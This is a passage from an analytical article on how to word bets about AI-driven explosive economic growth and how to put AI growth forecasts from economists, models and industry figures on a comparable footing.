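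Another question, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), concerns the Caplan bet itself. Its 43 forecasters gave him an 85 percent chance of winning. On that estimate his side was the better one to take, with an average gain of 0.85 × $500 − 0.15 × $2,000, or $125 in 2023 money.

Forecasts on closely related questions can be inconsistent. If there is an even chance that output will jump 30 percent above its peak by 2055, the median forecast for the fastest year of growth this century should be at least 30 percent. But the median was 11.2 percent on a Metaculus question about that fastest year, which is listed on the page for Barnett's question *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020). The gap is probably there because different people answered the two questions. The fastest-year question had 51 forecasters, and some may not have updated their answers for years.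 The wording can't explain the gap, because any year that passes the peak rule also has growth of at least 30 percent.

Two other questions depend on the arrival of advanced AI, so someone must first decide whether and when it has arrived. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* asks about growth of at least 30 percent in any of the following 15 years, and the forecast in December 2024 was 59 percent. Its title doesn't require GDP to reach a new peak, so on a literal reading a rebound from a disaster would count. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* uses a 25 percent threshold and counts years from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In early 2025 the median was about four years after AGI, and the range ran from two years before to almost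 fifteen years after. A dispute over when AGI arrived could change the answer more than any revision to GDP.

### Bets on more than growth

If AI caused a catastrophe before it caused a boom, the sceptics would win under every growth rule above. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that avoids this problem. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, expects AI to transform the world economy but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. The bet runs to the end of 2044, and he can win $5,000 from either kind of dramatic change. However, his winning would not show that growth had been explosive.

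The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a different wager, that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's list of indicators, which includes unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. DeBoer chose them because they are measurable, unlike AGI. But each added indicator is another way an ordinary recession could fall outside the definition of normal. The list therefore suits a question about disruption better than one about growth.

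### What wealth does to the odds

The 4 to 1 odds imply a 20 percent chance only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whether they win or lose. It probably isn't, because fast growth would make many people richer. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it halves when income doubles. Someone betting on fast growth who would be k times as rich if it happened then breaks even at a probability of k/(k + 4).

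| Income with fast growth, compared with slow growth | Break-even chance at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The same | 20 percent |
| 2 times | 33 percent |
| 4 times | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 71 percent |

If both sides expected to be twice as rich after explosive growth, the bet would attract only believers who put the chance of explosive growth above 33 percent, and a sceptic who put it at 30 percent could still accept. The stakes would then imply a lower probability than either side believed.

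The distortion is small in the 2026 bet, which pays out at the first qualifying quarter. Incomes might be 15 percent higher by then, which would move the break-even chance only to about 22 percent. The distortion would be much larger in a bet that paid out after five years of 30 percent growth, when output would be 3.7 times as large and the break-even chance about 48 percent.

Barnett and his opponents dealt with the problem by setting the stakes in American shares bought in 2023. Caplan explained that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right. If shares rose in proportion to incomes, the break-even chance would return to 20 percent, but higher interest rates could hold share prices back even as profits grew. The 2026 bettors index their stakes to consumer prices, which protects the winner from inflation but doesn't adjust for his being richer.

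MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his own income matters less than how much the charity could still do with $40,000. The distortion would run the other way for somebody who expected AI to take their job. A payout would be worth more to them in a boom than in normal times, so they might bet on explosive growth as insurance, even at odds that looked poor.

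None of the 2026 bettors has deposited money with a third party. Doing so would tie up $300,000 for up to seven years, and they rely on their reputations instead. That works for publicly known people betting moderate amounts, but strangers would need a deposit.

### Five invented paths

Parties can test a rule before signing it by applying it to invented economies. The table applies three rules to yearly world output over fifteen years, ignoring the deadlines. The first rule requires output to rise 30 percent from the previous year and has no peak clause. The second uses the 15 percent threshold and peak clause of the 2026 bet. The third is the Caplan version of Barnett's rule. The hyperbola has the same shape as the earlier one (e = 0.5), with growth starting at 10 percent. The last path is the machine sector from the earlier example.

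| Path | Output after 15 years (start = 1) | 30 percent on the year before | 15 percent above the peak | 30 percent above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30 percent, rises by 40 percent, then grows by 3 percent a year | 1.4 | Yes, year 2 | No | No |
| Grows by 35 percent once, then by 3 percent a year | 2.0 | Yes, year 1 | Yes, year 1 | Yes, year 1 |
| Grows by 12 percent every year | 5.5 | No | No | No |
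| Hyperbola | 14 | Yes, year 14 | Yes, year 7 | Yes, year 14 |
| Machine sector doubles every year, human consumption grows by 3 percent | 1,640 | Yes, year 5 | Yes, year 3 | Yes, year 5 |

Under the first rule, the first path counts as explosive in year 2, even though the economy is still 2 percent smaller than before the crash. Almost everyone would reject that result. The peak clause fixes this with almost no drawbacks.

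The second and third paths are a problem for all three rules. An economy that doubles in fifteen years qualifies, but one that grows more than fivefold doesn't. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would include the 12 percent path but wouldn't exclude the one-off jump. A level target over several years, like the one described earlier, handles both paths better.

On the hyperbola, whose equation has output becoming infinite in year 20, the rules give the same result but dates seven years apart. In a bet with a ten-year deadline, the fast-growth side would win with a 15 percent threshold and the sceptics with a 30 percent threshold.

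The machine sector passes every test, although human consumption grows no faster than usual. Whether someone accepts that result depends on whether they count all investment or only what people eventually consume.

The energy condition matters only if prices fall. If the price of each machine halved every year as the number doubled, chain-weighted growth would stay near 6 percent and Caplan would win. Suppose the machines used 5 percent of the world's energy at the start, their use doubled along with their number, and all other use grew by 1 percent a year. Total energy use would then rise by 45 percent in year 5, and Sanders would have to pay. Most people who saw factories spreading that fast would think Sanders's version gave the right answer.

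### A checklist and a model rule

Before agreeing to a rule, the parties should be able to answer these questions from its text alone:

- Which published series decides, with which weights across countries, and what replaces it if it ends?
- Which edition of the figures counts, both for the latest year and for the earlier peak?
- Does the deadline apply to the year of production or to the date of publication?
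- Can a rebound, a war boom or a single unusual year win?
- Who settles a dispute, and has that person agreed to do it?
- Will the payment still be worth having if the believers are right?
- Who wins if a catastrophe comes first?

The model rule below is for a bet on world output. It keeps the usual 30 percent threshold but requires growth to average that much per year over three years, which multiplies output by 1.3³, or 2.197.

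1. Explosive growth has happened if real GWP in any year from 2030 to 2045 is at least 2.197 times its highest value in any year up to and including the third year before.
2. Rapid growth, a lesser result with its own stake, has happened if real GWP in any of those years is at least twice its highest value in any year up to and including the seventh year before.
3. The source is the IMF's world growth rate at market exchange rates, linked into an index. The October *World Economic Outlook* of the following year supplies the figures for the year in question and for all earlier years.
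4. If the multiple is within 0.1 of the target, the next October's edition decides. No later revision reopens the result.
5. If the IMF stops publishing the series, the World Bank's replaces it. An arbiter named in the contract, or a named deputy, settles anything else.
6. The cause of the growth doesn't matter. If a catastrophe makes it impossible to settle the bet, nobody pays.
7. The person who announces the result also publishes the growth of household consumption per human being, which doesn't affect who wins.
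8. The loser pays in shares of a named world index fund, bought when the parties signed.

Only the hyperbola and the machine sector count as explosive under the first clause, the hyperbola in year 15 and the machine sector in year 5. The 12 percent path meets the second clause. The one-off jump and the rebound meet neither.

| Clause | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year multiple | Excludes one-off jumps of less than about twofold | Result comes years after the growth starts |
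| Seven-year multiple | Rewards long runs of double-digit growth | Two results to explain, and two stakes |
| One IMF series at market rates | No arguments about weights | Less weight on growth in poorer countries, and falling prices can hide a machine boom |
| Close-call band | Small revisions rarely decide the bet | Up to a year's extra delay |
| Named substitute and arbiter | Survives the end of the series | The parties must trust one person's judgement |
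| No test of cause | Nobody has to prove what AI did | A war economy could win |
| Consumption published alongside | Shows whether people shared in the growth | Extra work, and no money depends on getting it right |
| Payment in shares | Keeps some value if the world gets much richer | Depends on shares rising with incomes |

The delay is the most serious of these drawbacks. If world growth jumped to 30 percent a year in January 2030, output would first reach the three-year multiple in 2033. The October 2034 edition would show this, but the result would be so close to the target that the parties would have to wait until October 2035. World output would by then be about 4.5 times its level at the start of the boom. The rule in the 2026 bet, applied to a similar boom in the United States, would have settled within ten months. A quarterly rule like that one is better for anyone who wants a warning,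 although a single odd year might trigger it.

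## Comparing forecasts that use different definitions

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to growth in a column headed "Annual Excess Growth". The figures run from 0.07 percent for Daron Acemoglu to 30 percent for Epoch AI's GATE model. The column mixes output growth with productivity growth, and American growth with European and world growth. Its two highest figures are total growth rates, not the extra growth from AI. Cunningham's notes on each paper explain most of these differences, but a chart that copies only the column omits the notes.

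Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, partly converted the forecasts before drawing such a chart, applying every growth rate to American GDP and adding 2 percent where a forecaster gave only the extra growth. He found a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars between the forecasts by 2035, which appears to be a sum over ten years. An economy of $31 trillion in 2026 would produce about $330 trillion in 2035 if it grew by 30 percent a year, against $37 trillion at 2.1 percent. The gap in that year is about $290 trillion, while the gaps in all ten years add up to about $980 trillion. The calculation also assumes 30 percent growth from the first year and applies it to one country, although GATE is a model of the world economy.

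### Six conversions

Making two forecasts comparable requires checking each one's region, measure and period, whether it gives a level or a rate, whether it counts total growth or only extra growth, and what it is conditional on.

The region a forecast covers can change its figure by half. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, and raise world GDP by 7 percent over a similar period, or about 0.7 points a year. The region matters even more when growth is fast. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If American GDP grew by 15 percent in a year and the rest of the world's by 3 percent, world output would grow by about 6 percent, a little less than in the 2021 rebound.

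Total factor productivity (TFP) usually rises by less than output, because higher productivity leads firms to invest more. The OECD estimated in 2024 that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel convert TFP gains into output gains with a long-run multiplier of about 1.5, which is consistent with those ranges. With that multiplier, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year for TFP would imply about 0.1 points for GDP. But the multiplier varies. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP in 2030 is 13.4 percent above its no-AI path and GDP is 32.4 percent above it, partly because the capital stock is 56 percent larger.

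Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that AI could make GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, or about 2.6 percentage points of extra growth a year. They assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. They based that assumption partly on work by Goldman Sachs, so their forecast is not independent of Goldman's.

Confusing extra growth with total growth can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects total US growth of 2.5 percent, while Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 percentage points of extra growth. Adding a 2 percent baseline to the Goldman Sachs figure gives 3.5 percent, which the surveyed economists expect only if AI progress is rapid.

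Forecasts of similar total gains can imply different annual rates if they cover different periods. IMF economists applied Acemoglu's method to Europe with very similar assumptions: AI can affect about 20 percent of tasks, 23 percent of those are worth automating, and automation saves 27 percent of labour costs. They got a gain of about 1 percent over five years, or 0.2 percentage points a year. Acemoglu got 0.7 percent for the United States over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Most of the threefold difference in annual rates comes from spreading a similar gain over half as many years.

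Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's 2023 forecast combines a one-off gain of 18 percent over ten years with a lasting increase of 1 percentage point in the growth rate. Together these add 2.8 points a year to growth in the first decade and 1 point a year afterwards, or about 1.9 points a year averaged over twenty years.

The table applies these conversions to some of Cunningham's entries. It treats productivity gains as GDP gains, assuming that people work as much as before, and multiplies TFP gains by 1.5.

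| Forecast | Figure in the collection | What it measures | Extra GDP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | American TFP over ten years | 0.1 |
| IMF | 0.2 | European TFP over five years | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | American labour productivity, for ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP after ten years | 2.6 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Productivity in the first ten years | 2.8, then 1 |
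| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth when AI automates all work within twenty years | about 16 |
| GATE | 30 | Total growth in world output | about 27 |

The forecasts still range from 0.1 to 27 points. The last two rows are far above the others mainly because of their assumptions about AI. Korinek and Suh calculated what would happen if AI took over all work, while Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI that changes less than 5 percent of tasks within ten years, so their results don't contradict each other.

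### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said one of the company's models projected that US GDP would reach $44 trillion by 2030. That is almost 50 percent above the current level of just over $30 trillion, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

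Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* traces the $44 trillion figure to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Anthropic's page about the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, gives $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, so this is real GDP. If prices rose by 2 percent a year for five years, nominal GDP would be about $49 trillion.

The $44.4 trillion is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, which implies that GDP would be about $33.5 trillion without AI. AI therefore accounts for about $11 trillion of the increase, and ordinary growth accounts for the rest.

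"By 2030" means January 2030, three and a half years after the scenario starts in mid-2026. GDP rises by 40 percent over that period, an average of about 10 percent a year. Growth is fastest in the last twelve months, at 15.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues express growth rates as changes in logarithms, so the ordinary percentage is higher, at 16.6 percent. This agrees with Anthropic's statement that the economy would be doubling every 4.5 years. The difference between the two measures could affect the outcome of a bet like Moll's. If population grew by 0.5 percent, output per person would rise by 16.1 percent, clearly above his 15 percent threshold. Mistaking 15.4 for an ordinary percentage would give 14.8 percent, which is in the range where the parties wait for a later estimate.

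The figure also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenario with different assumptions, and their results imply GDP of between about $40.7 trillion and $48 trillion.

Clark's figure is not a forecast. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In Bangkok, Clark said the figure depended on AI spreading through the economy in the coming year. A month earlier, he had said he expected AI to spread more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

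### Asking how much richer people will be

The method of Moll and Imas, described earlier, starts from how much richer people will be in 15 years. If they will be M times as rich, average annual growth is M^(1/15) − 1. The last column of the table shows how long the same rise would take at 2 percent a year, the usual growth rate of income per person in rich countries.

| Rise in income over 15 years | Average growth a year | Time it takes at 2 percent |
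|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.7 percent | 35 years |
| Threefold | 7.6 percent | 55 years |
| Fivefold | 11.3 percent | 81 years |
| Tenfold | 16.6 percent | 116 years |
| 51-fold | 30 percent | 199 years |

Most people find it hard to say whether 5 or 15 percent growth is plausible, but they can roughly judge whether an average family will live like today's rich by 2041. Asking about living standards also puts the answers of forecasters who use different definitions in the same unit. That unit is an amount per person, so comparing the answers with a forecast of total output requires adding population growth.

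The method gives only an average, which can hide much faster growth in the later years. If growth is 3 percent for five years and 15 percent for the next ten, people end up 4.7 times as rich, and growth averages 10.9 percent. A threefold rise over the same 15 years averages 7.6 percent, so someone who thinks people could become at most three times as rich still can't rule out a year or two of growth above 10 percent. Moll and Imas's own forecast about growth above 10 percent is therefore a stronger claim than a judgement about the level alone would support.

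### The survey of economists

For the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for US GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in most official and private forecasts.

The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year up to 2050, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

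These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of very fast growth. An 80 percent range leaves a 10 percent chance of growth above its upper end, here 7 percent. Multiplying that by 14 percent gives 1.4 percent, though this combines an average with a median and ignores the slower scenarios. That is still far below the 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 at which MacAskill's side of the August 2026 bet breaks even.

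Karger and colleagues calculate that annual growth of 2.5 percent would bring real GDP to $43.7 trillion in 2050. That is almost exactly Clark's figure for 2030, but the two figures appear to be in different years' dollars. Working back from 2050 at 2.5 percent gives about $23.6 trillion for 2025, roughly the size of the American economy in 2017 dollars. In the 2025 dollars Clark used, the economists' figure for 2050 would be around $56 trillion.

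How a survey asks the question may matter as much as whom it asks. The public's median forecast in this survey was also 2.5 percent. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead asked nearly 11,000 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030. That result depends on the model, and the public may have become more optimistic between the surveys. But people asked for a GDP forecast may also start from past growth and adjust too little for their beliefs about AI.

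### Forecasts that resist conversion

The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe. The question specifies the region, the measure and the period, but "substantial" could mean half a percentage point or ten.

Elon Musk's forecast of December 2025, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025), doesn't specify how growth would be measured. He wrote that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months, or by late June 2027. He was replying to a post about the American economy, which had grown at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. NDTV Profit mistakenly calls that figure year-on-year growth. If Musk meant an annualized quarterly rate, output would have to rise by only 2.4 percent in one quarter to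 reach 10 percent.

Moll and Imas quote a tweet in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year. But Douglas doesn't give a doubling time in the part they quote, and two doublings in a decade would need growth of only 15 percent a year.

### The main forecasts on one footing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that he could "see a world" in which AI brought growth in developed countries to 10 or 15 percent, as quoted in *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. The table lists these statements with the other forecasts, all as total real growth.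 The fourth column subtracts 2 percentage points for rich countries and 3 for the world.

| Forecast | Region and period | Total growth a year | Points above normal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | United States, to 2050 | 2.5 percent | 0.5 | Forecast |
| The same economists, rapid AI progress | United States, to 2050 | 3.5 percent | 1.5 | Conditional on a scenario with a 14 percent chance |
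| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies, next 10 to 15 years | Below 10 percent | Below 8 | Forecast |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | United States, year to January 2030 | 2.4 percent | 0.4 | Scenario without a probability |
| Substantial | The same | 5.5 percent | 3.5 | The same |
| Extreme (Clark's $44 trillion) | The same | 16.6 percent | 14.6 | The same |
| Amodei | Developed countries, no date | 10 to 15 percent | 8 to 13 | Possibility |
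| GATE, default settings | World, by 2035 | 30 percent | 27 | Model result |
| Aschenbrenner | Region not stated, decade from 2024 | 30 percent or more | 27 or more | Possibility |

Some forecasts that appear to disagree do not. Clark's figure and the extreme scenario are the same result. An economist whose median forecast is 2.5 percent can agree with Amodei that a world with 10 percent growth is possible. Amodei's statement contradicts Moll and Imas only if he meant the next 15 years. GATE describes what a planner would do to make people as well off as possible over time, not what investors will do. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally predict that American growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years.

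Conversion widens the disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The rapid scenario in the economists' survey includes robots that outperform people at most physical work, while Korinek and colleagues leave such robots out of all their scenarios. Yet the economists expect growth of 3.5 percent in that rapid scenario, about a fifth of the rate in the extreme scenario and an eighth of GATE's. AI experts are more optimistic, but Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only the respondents from the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent.

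The economists' main reasons were that firms adopt new technology slowly, that human labour remains a bottleneck in many industries, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these constraints. Korinek and colleagues get fast growth mainly by assuming that AI reaches half of all tasks by 2030 and that people use it for 60 percent of the work it could do.

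US GDP growth around 2030 will partly test the survey and the scenarios, which both cover that period. Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios barely differ before 2028, so two more years of ordinary growth would fit all of them.
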